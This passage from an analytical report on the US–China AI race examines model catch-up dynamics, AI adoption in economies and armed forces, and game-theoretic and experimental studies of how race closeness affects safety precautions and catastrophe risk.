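The gap stops changing when *G* = 5/*k*. If *k* = 1, it settles at 5 points, or about four months of the leader's progress. From a gap of 8 points, the follower would gain 17 points a year and draw closer. From a gap of 2, it would gain only 11 and fall further behind. If *k* = 0.5, the gap settles at 10 points.

Spillovers should therefore produce a steady lag. The follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it can overtake the leader only if its own research outpaces the leader's. The leader cannot keep widening its lead, because a larger gap gives the follower more to learn from.

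A steady lag doesn't show how much the follower copies. SCSP reports scores on Epoch AI's index of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. The catch-up model reproduces that 5-point gap if *k* = 1 and the follower makes 9 points of progress on its own, but also if *k* = 0.5 and it makes 11.5 points. People who think distillation is essential and people who think it hardly matters can therefore both explain the same record.

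The real gap also fluctuates more than the gap in the model. SCSP puts it at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Cloutier and colleagues explain such swings as a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with a breakthrough and the others then work out what it did. They find that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era: about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 after o1-preview and 4.8 after Claude Opus 4.5. In the model, that would mean a rising *k*. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the last figure depends on which model is used as the starting point. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

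The model can also illustrate what American restrictions might do. Better defences against distillation would lower *k*, and limits on chips would mainly slow the follower's own work.

| Follower's own progress per year | *k* | Gap settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 1 | 5 points | 4 months |
| 7 points | 1 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 9 points | 0.5 | 10 points | 9 months |
| 7 points | 0.5 | 14 points | 12 months |

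Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months, which would fit a halving of *k*. Ending distillation would halve *k* only if distillation accounted for half of all spillovers. The gap would also widen slowly. If *k* fell from 1 to 0.5, the gap would grow from 5 points to 5.6 after three months and 7 after a year, so the quiet months were too short to reveal much. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Losing that compute would slow Moonshot's own research as well as its copying.

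tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports. If the leader in the model stopped completely with a 5-point lead, the follower would draw level in a little over five months. Ending all spillovers on the same day would extend this to less than seven, because most of the follower's progress is its own.

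### If AI speeds up AI research

The leader's pace can change. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures when reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. If AI does a growing share of AI research, the leader's pace could rise again and keep rising, because each better model would help build the next. At three times the present pace, a four-month lead would equal 14 points instead of about 5.

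OpenAI already uses AI in this way. Kahn reports that in September the company described how AI was accelerating its research, while Pachocki warned that the faster progress was creating new dangers.

Such feedback would let the leader keep pulling away only if it were at least as strong as the spillovers. Suppose each extra point of capability adds *c* points a year to the speed of a country's research, in both countries. The gap then grows by 5 + *cG* − *kG* a year. If *c* is smaller than *k*, the gap still settles, at 5/(*k* − *c*). With *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, that is 10 points. If *c* is equal to *k* or larger, the gap grows without limit.

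Someone tracking only the lag in months could miss the widening gap completely. With *k* = 1 and *c* = 1.2, the gap would grow from 5 points to about 20 in two years. But the leader would by then be improving eleven times as fast as at the start, so the lag would fall from about four months to less than two.

There are good reasons to doubt that *c* would stay so high. Agents can write code quickly but still have to wait for experiments. If half of a project's time goes into training runs that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast agents would only double its speed. Lambert suggests that performance may rise only with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain would require multiplying compute by the same factor again. But a shortage of compute would hold back China more than the United States, so it could slow the runaway without preventing the leader from pulling ahead.

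Leaks also help the follower catch up, as does access to the leader's AI tools. The three American agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to develop its own software. A Chinese laboratory that can use the leader's agents gains some of the speedup the leader gets from them. Cloutier and colleagues expect the methods to spread as well, and write that "nothing stays secret forever".

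American companies can slow these leaks by keeping their strongest models for internal use, so that outsiders cannot distil or work with them. They also have a source of training data that is hard to copy. Interconnects AI expects closed laboratories to pull ahead by learning from the work people do with tools such as Claude Code, where users bring new problems every day and their reactions show whether the model has solved them.

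## Use of AI in the economy and the armed forces

A follower can match a rival's model within months, but adopting AI across a country takes years. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, a country ten points behind would need about two and a half years to reach the leader's present level, roughly five times as long as China's lag in models.

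### Diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this slower process decides which countries gain power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) deals with general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. The industries that use such a technology are far larger than the industry that makes it, so most of the economic gain comes from use. The gain arrives late because firms first have to redesign their work and train people. Ding argues that the country that adopts the technology most widely pulls ahead, even if another country invented it. He emphasises "skill infrastructure", the colleges, training programmes and technical standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

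One of his cases is the American rise in the late nineteenth century. European universities led in much of the science, and German firms came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes. The American advantage lay in machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that parts became interchangeable. Gunmakers developed the methods, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars later adopted them. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, who carried the methods from one industry to the next. The United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy without leading in most of the new science.

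A country with a less capable AI model can save more working time than its rival if its people use AI more widely. Suppose country A's model saves 12% of the time on any task where people use it, and country B's saves 10%. If people use AI for a fifth of all work in A and two-fifths in B, A saves 2.4% of its working time and B saves 4%. Without wider adoption, A would need a model that saves 20% to match B.

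Ding's theory rests on a small sample of three industrial revolutions. Daniel Drezner's review of the book, in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), is titled "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Politics clearly affects the spread of AI, since US export controls and Chinese import limits help determine which firms can get chips.

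A more serious objection is that AI able to do research may differ from earlier technologies. AI agents can write the software that connects a model to a firm's systems, whereas electricity could not rewire a factory or train electricians, so the delay that Ding describes could be shorter. A laboratory with such AI might also produce new weapons, drugs or better AI while the rest of the economy changed little, in which case power would come from one small sector after all. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman describes American strategy as a bet on AGI of this kind, though he doubts that reaching it six months earlier would put a country in a categorically different position.

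The objection is strongest for AI research and hacking, where both the work and the product are software. It is weaker for drugs, which still need trials, and missiles, which still need factories. Experience so far also supports Ding's theory, because models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026 but only a fifth of American firms were using AI by May 2026. His theory would be much weaker if AI sped up AI research so much that the leader pulled away faster than others could learn from it.

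### Adoption by firms and the public

Estimates of American AI adoption at the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%, depending on the survey. The lowest comes from the Census Bureau, which asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about use in any business function. Allen reports that the change raised the figure for manufacturing by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 5% to 12%.

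The highest figure comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which weights each firm by its number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, and they use AI more than small firms do. Allen thinks the mix of firms in each survey explains a considerable share of the difference. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that weighting the bureau's own survey by employment raises its figure only from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Much of the rest may come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Allen notes that senior managers may now feel pressure to say they use AI.

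In China, the main figures come from the state-run China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports more than 700 million at the end of June. Neither article explains how recently or how often a person must use AI to be counted as a user.

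Microsoft uses the same method to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in the United States and China. It measures activity on its own platforms, including more than a billion Windows devices, and adjusts for other devices. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports estimates of 26.3% for the United States and 15.4% for China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the data cover parts of China poorly. The American figure had risen to 33.0% by the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

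| Who or what counts as an adopter | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firm that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | May 2026 | 19.8% of firms | U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firm whose executives report using AI, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
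| US worker who uses generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% of the labour force | Allen |
| American who uses generative AI outside work | November 2025 | About 50% of the population | Allen |
| Chinese "user" of generative AI, not defined | June 2026 | Over 700 million people | Xinhua |
| Working-age person who used a generative AI product, estimated by Microsoft | 2025 | US 26.3%, China 15.4% | Campus Technology |

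Surveys from each country showed similar levels of use in late 2025, with about half of Americans using generative AI outside work and 43% of Chinese people using it at all. Microsoft estimated that Americans were 1.7 times as likely as Chinese people to use it. Microsoft probably undercounts Chinese users because many of them use AI only on a phone, while the Chinese survey, by CNNIC, may count people who have tried a chatbot once. The data support a modest American lead or rough equality, but not a large Chinese lead.

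All of these surveys count an occasional user the same as a heavy one. But an employee who sends a few questions a week adds much less to a country's output than an engineer who leaves several agents running all day. In the week before the November survey, 12% of American workers used generative AI every working day. In the Atlanta survey, 35% of executives said they used AI for an hour a week or less. 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！* (2026) reports that 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions, while 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides.

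### Chinese factories and American software

China's main programme for spreading AI is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes it as an effort to build AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. The State Council wants the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Froman gives the same percentages as shares of key industrial sectors with AI embedded in them. That would be a much more ambitious target, because a country could meet the official one largely by selling phones with built-in assistants.

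Official figures for factories also conflict. Froman cites an estimate from China's industry ministry that more than 60% of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025. CNNIC's figure for June 2026 is just over 30% of all manufacturers above an official size threshold. Even the lower figure is well above the share of American manufacturers that use AI, about 12%, but the American survey includes the smallest workshops. Across all industries, 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees use AI, so a comparison limited to larger manufacturers might show little difference.

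China has a clearer lead in industrial robots. Froman reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. China's manufacturing output is less than twice America's, so size alone can't explain a ratio of almost nine to one. However, most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no advanced AI, so the installations are better evidence of where China could use AI in production than of how much it already does. Froman also reports that nearly half the manufacturing equipment sold in China in the previous year had functions such as machine vision or autonomous control, which is better evidence of actual use.

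Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 in 2025 and that carmakers are trying them on assembly lines. 央视新闻 expects Chinese companies to build more than 100,000 in 2026. Neither figure measures how many robots do useful work. Chan considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the world leaders in self-driving technology, another form of physical AI, but thinks American robot makers may struggle to match Chinese production.

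American use of AI is strongest in office work and software. In May 2026, 39.7% of American firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers. Allen reports that over 60% of workers in finance and in professional services used generative AI at work. OpenAI and Anthropic have about ten times the revenue of China's leading AI firms. Revenue is imperfect evidence of use because Chinese companies charge less and give many models away, but a firm that keeps paying for coding agents presumably finds them worth the money.

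Tokens would be a better measure of how much work AI does. 央视新闻 reports that the six most-used models in a global ranking by tokens all came from Chinese teams, but it doesn't name the ranking. Such rankings usually come from marketplaces where developers choose models partly on price, so they leave out most customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Chan's evidence on open-weight models is firmer. Chinese ones have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But when an American company runs a Chinese model, the productivity gain goes mainly to the American economy.

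### Adoption capacity in armed forces

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that how a military innovation spreads and who gains from it are determined by how much it costs and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required comparatively little reorganisation, so they favoured rich states. If an innovation is cheap but requires major reorganisation, a newcomer may gain more than an established power whose officers built their careers on the old methods.

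Adopting aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. According to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the British navy, which led the world in battleships, invented the carrier in 1918 but used its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed, although by then it was well known how it worked.

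AI tends to lower the financial barrier to adoption, because civilian companies pay for most of the research and software is easy to copy. Any armed force can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. In 2018 Horowitz expected running a trained algorithm to take far less computing power than training it, but running many copies of a large model is expensive too. The organisational barrier depends on how AI is used. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, was fairly easy to adopt because it sped up existing work without threatening any senior group. The X-47B, an uncrewed aircraft that could land itself on a carrier, met bureaucratic resistance and never went into production. An air force run by fighter pilots would find swarms of cheap drones even harder to adopt.

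Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023) extends diffusion theory to armed forces. It argues that general-purpose technologies affect many kinds of military activity, but only after a long delay and partly by making the civilian economy more productive. Under Horowitz's theory, the delay may be longest for the strongest armed force. If China reached parity in AI models, it could therefore end up behind or ahead in military use, depending on which side reorganised better.

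### What the Pentagon and the PLA have fielded

American officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon used AI software from Project Maven to help identify targets for air strikes in the Middle East in February 2024. The Pentagon later bought a wider system, Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, and in 2025 it raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. In July 2025 it also awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. These purchases show that the armed forces have access to good models, but they give little evidence of how much better the forces fight with them.

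American autonomous weapons are less mature. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in 2024 that AI had flown a modified F-16 in close combat manoeuvres against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board. Two prototype uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany fighters first flew in the second half of 2025. The Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 under its Replicator programme, but press reports put deliveries by then in the hundreds. SMA (2020) summarises a talk in which Horowitz warned of such a gap between American rhetoric and action.

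Most public evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, concerns equipment on display. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. That November, its air force released video of an uncrewed GJ-11 flying beside a crewed fighter. Neither the parade nor the video shows how much these machines can do without a human operator.

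Claims that the PLA uses large language models rest mainly on procurement notices. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, but it couldn't establish whether suppliers had built all the products it examined. Procurement notices don't show whether soldiers use a product. A tender shows only that a unit wanted it and perhaps had money for it, and an award shows only that a supplier agreed to deliver it. Fedasiuk, who announced China's parity in July 2026, had earlier co-written a study for Georgetown University's CSET of 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. The contracts covered uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and maintenance, so the PLA's interest in AI went beyond doctrine.

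Other claims rest on doctrine alone. China's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and PLA writers have discussed AI that helps commanders plan and decide faster than an enemy. These texts show only what the PLA wants to become. The Pentagon's strategy papers deserve the same caution, as Replicator shows.

The public record favours the United States, partly because the United States is more open about its budgets and tests. PLA procurement notices leave out secret purchases, so China may have fielded more than they show. Secrecy cannot explain the American advantage in recent combat experience with these tools, however, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

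### Indicators of parity in usable power

The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* criticises Americans for judging the contest by their own preferred measures, such as frontier benchmarks and data centre size. A benchmark measures what one copy of a model can do after a tester has set it up properly, but not how many copies a country can run, how much work they do or whether anyone acts on the results. Benchmark gaps can also change within weeks of a model release, whereas a country's factories and armed forces change over years.

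To show that two countries are at parity in economic use of AI, researchers would have to ask firms of the same size in both countries the same question, weight the answers by employment and record hours of use. No published survey does this for China and the United States. Microsoft's comes closest, but it counts the people who use AI rather than the work they do with it, and its data are weakest for China. Equal productivity gains in the industries that use AI most would be stronger evidence of parity than a survey of use.

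For armed forces, the best indicators are the share of units that use a system routinely, the time a new model takes to reach them, and results in exercises where an opponent jams signals and feeds the system false information. Changes in training and promotion also matter, because in Horowitz's theory they are the hardest part of adoption. Contract values and numbers of drones are easier to find but can rise without any of these changing.

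Hacking is the main exception to the case against benchmarks. A small team can use a new model to attack a network without retraining an army or rebuilding a factory, so both of Horowitz's barriers are low. Kimi K3 completed none of the browser attacks in ExploitBench, and that result is therefore better evidence about usable power than the model's small deficit on a general index.

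## How a close race affects the care each side takes

Safety work takes time, staff and compute that a developer could use to make its models more capable. A country that is far ahead may be able to test its models thoroughly and keep its lead, while one whose rival is level with it may fear that every month of testing will let the rival pull ahead. Many people therefore expect a close race to be the most dangerous kind, which formal models of AI races support only in part. The danger depends heavily on whether each side can see what the other is doing and still has time to respond.

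### Racing to the Precipice

The standard model comes from "Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates its equations. Each player, which can be a company or a country, has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The player with the highest score builds transformative AI first, and avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own safety level *s*.

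A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *E*, where *E* is enmity. A player with *E* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with *E* = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two players know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower can expect (1 − *E*)*s*. To win instead, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat if

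(1 − *E*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*E*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without provoking the follower into undercutting it, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*E*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *E*.

The model measures the lead in the same units as safety, so a player with a lead of 1 could take every precaution and still match a rival that took none. If full precautions took twelve months, a lead of 0.05 would be about two and a half weeks and a lead of 0.4 about five months. These leads are roughly what the two sides claimed in the July dispute over how far China trailed.

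| Enmity | Winner's safety with a lead of 0.05 | Winner's safety with a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 100% |

When two players are exactly equal in capability and there is any enmity between them, neither takes any safety precautions. The slightly less careful player would win outright, so each undercuts the other until no precautions are left, much as two shops selling identical goods cut their prices down to cost.

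Extra competitors raise the risk of disaster because they bring the top two closer together. If *n* players' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and μ is smaller than *E*, the average risk is 1 − μ/(*E*(*n* + 1)). With μ = 0.5 and *E* = 1, the average risk is 83% for two players and 92% for five.

The result changes if the players don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose both have chosen safety *s*, and one considers cutting it by a small amount *x*. With two players, this raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and winning is worth *Es* more to it than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of races that it would have won anyway, which costs it *x*/2. The gain and the cost balance at

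*s* = μ/(2*E*).

With μ = 0.5 and *E* = 1, both players choose 25% safety. If they knew each other's capabilities, the winner's safety would average only 17%. Secrecy helps here because neither player can be sure of winning by cutting safety slightly. It does harm when one player is far ahead without knowing it, because that player could have been more cautious and still won. In this example, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer only when the lead is larger than 0.25, which happens in a quarter of races.

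These results rest on strong assumptions. The players choose once and cannot react, and the higher score always wins under full information. Losing is never worse than disaster, and at *E* = 1 the two are equally bad, so a government that feared human extinction more than Chinese or American dominance would not fit that case.

### When both countries prefer to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, change two of these assumptions. Disaster can be much worse than losing, and the more capable country wins only with some probability. Their model concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Two countries each decide whether to race or to pause. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

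*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A larger σ makes the lead a less reliable guide to who will win.

A country that pauses is completely safe if it wins, while one that races has a safety level of *s* = 0.85, so its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. In return for the risk, racing against a rival that pauses helps a country as much as adding 0.15 to its capability would.

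With σ = 0.5, racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to about 57% at parity, but only from 88% to about 91% if the country is already ahead by Δ = 1. A frontrunner with a large lead therefore has less reason to race. A laggard that is behind by the same amount gains only a little by racing, from 12% to 15%, but it also has little to lose.

Whether the gain is worth the risk depends on *C*, the cost of a catastrophe. A value of 1 means that a catastrophe is as far below a complete defeat as a safe victory is above it. If the rival is pausing, a country prefers to pause as well when

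*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *q* − 1,

where *q* is the probability that the rival would win if both paused, and *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (winning and losing are equally good) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A pause by both countries is stable only if *C* is high enough for each of them. The table applies the condition to a winner-takes-all race.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Frontrunner's chance if both pause | Frontrunner pauses if *C* is at least | Laggard pauses if *C* is at least |
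|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0 | 3.56 |

When uncertainty is high, racing at parity isn't worthwhile even if a catastrophe is no worse than losing. A country that races has a 57% chance of winning and an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which multiply to about 0.49, less than the 0.50 it can expect from pausing. When uncertainty is low, racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%, so it is worthwhile unless a catastrophe would be much worse than losing.

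The laggard's condition is always harder to meet than the leader's, and it becomes harder as the gap grows, because a country that expects to lose has less to protect. A mutual pause is therefore easiest to sustain at parity, when both countries have an equal chance of a safe victory and so an equal reason to protect it. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the 2016 model.

A gap can still reduce the danger when neither country would pause at parity. With σ = 0.1 and *C* = 1.5, two equal countries both race, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one has an 88% chance of winning, it pauses while the other races. The racing country then wins about 38% of the time, and the risk falls to just under 6%. But if *C* is 2, equal countries can both pause and avoid the risk, while unequal ones still face a risk of nearly 6%.

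Equal countries may also fail to pause when both would like to. With σ = 0.1, a country at parity will pause while its rival races only if *C* is at least 8.9. For any *C* between 1.6 and 8.9, it is stable for both to pause and also for both to race, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing polls, expert statements and the creation of government safety institutes. This is weak evidence about *C*, because a government can create an institute without valuing caution above victory. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their result still holds, but it only describes what countries with certain preferences would do.

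*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's 2022 model of international technology races as a race to use a risky technology in which waiting allows further learning. Learning is worth most to a country that could still win after waiting. A laggard that expects its rival to finish first gains little from a year of tests, so it has more reason to cut corners, but only if the gap is small enough that doing so could let it win.

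### When each side can watch and respond

The United States and China can adjust their level of safety over time. Fudenberg and Koh model two rivals that can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than the rivals' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable rival has moved ahead of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

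Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. If both slow down to the speed of safety research, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A company that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, which is more, because its rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, the risk that comes with racing:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the rivals cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
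- If it is between the two amounts, both racing and slowing down together are stable.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, slowing down together is stable and a permanent race isn't.

In the stable slowdown, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research stops or slows until the follower catches up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research. The leader gives up its lead because a follower that expects to lose won't slow down until it has drawn level.

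Waiting for the follower works only if the follower slows down once it is level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. If the follower will never slow down, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by continuing to race. It therefore keeps racing, although both would be better off if they slowed down together.

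Hidden capability makes such restraint harder. A company that can secretly use a new model internally can break an agreement and build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the slowdown can survive a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. By the end of that delay, a company that cheated would be earning 84% more than if it had kept to the agreement. If the delay is longer, cheating becomes more profitable overall than complying, and the slowdown collapses.

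In the 2016 model, secrecy makes the race safer because it reduces the temptation to undercut a rival. In the second model, secrecy is harmful because restraint depends on each side seeing whether the other has kept its word. The second model seems closer to the current race, since American and Chinese companies release new AI systems every few months and watch one another closely. If so, the powerful systems that American companies reportedly keep for internal use are a problem for safety as well as for measurement.

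*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race between rivals that can't restart once they stop. If each learns immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain from further progress. If they find out slowly, racing until disaster strikes can become a stable outcome.

In a model where each side doubts whether its rival would ever stop, both race to disaster when trust is low and almost always stop when it is high. At moderate levels of trust, detecting slightly faster that the rival has stopped can make things worse, because each side is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. Much faster detection solves this problem.

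*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a race between three companies. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper assumes, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, that racing companies get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Restraint by a single company achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Since the 75% and the 18 months are assumed, the comparison between racing and a shared rule is more informative than either number.

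Gan also considers companies that immediately publish every advance. In this model, publishing keeps the companies at parity, so they have no reason to race, and each company's research makes its own models more dangerous. They therefore slow down to the same pace as under the common rule. Chinese open-weight releases don't have this effect because they come with a delay and the leading American companies don't publish their own models' weights in return.

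### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

In the models of Roussel and of Fudenberg and Koh, a sufficiently bad catastrophe makes both sides stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion in a paper that first appeared in December 2025. Two countries are about to deploy artificial general intelligence worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability π, and a failure costs *each* of them *D*. If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first expects

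π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, no matter how large *D* is. Deployment is worth more than nothing only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

Between these two values, a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". With *I* = 1, π = 0.85 and *D* = 20, it runs from about 1.2 to 4.7. If *D* rises to 100, the upper end rises to 18.8 and the lower end does not change.

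A country that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an even stronger motive to deploy first. With *D* = 20, suppose it believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.80. Preventing the rival from going first is then worth 20 × 0.05 = 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the country will deploy a system of any value. Its eagerness to race increases with its fear of catastrophe.

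Catastrophe cancels out of Tan's calculation because a country can't reduce the danger by waiting, since its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. In Roussel's model, countries can reduce the danger by pausing, so *C* stays in their calculation. Tan draws a contrast with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which countries choose before the race begins and cooperation becomes stable once the cost of failure exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will not stop.

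The two approaches therefore disagree mainly about whether a country can influence its rival. If Beijing would deploy a dangerous system regardless of what Washington did, Tan's logic would apply, and American restraint would be pointless at any gap small enough for China to deploy at about the same time. But if each government would wait as long as it saw the other waiting, Tan's model would leave out the most important option.

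### An AI race with human players

Researchers can study how people behave in a simplified version of the competition between the United States and China, since they cannot rerun the real one with a different gap between the two. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual game, in which developers copy whatever has worked for others. Unsafe developers move *v* times as fast as safe ones but may suffer a setback. In a short race for a large prize, everyone does better with safe development if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*, but safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). With *v* = 1.5, developers end up unsafe when the risk is between 33% and 78%, even though they would all do better developing safely.

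Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online for money. They told pairs of participants to imagine running rival technology companies. In every round, both chose at the same time between a Safe action, worth one step of progress, and an Unsafe one, worth 1.5 steps. The Unsafe action also paid more immediately:

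| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most progress won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners, but not losers, then risked losing everything they had earned in the game. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

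Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each in a game of nine rounds, the expected length. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect 27 points each. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a careful rival would win the whole prize unless a setback occurred, a risk of less than 7%, and would expect about 103 points. This is the same temptation as in the 2016 model, where a slight cut in safety is enough to win an even race.

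Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%. A player's taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

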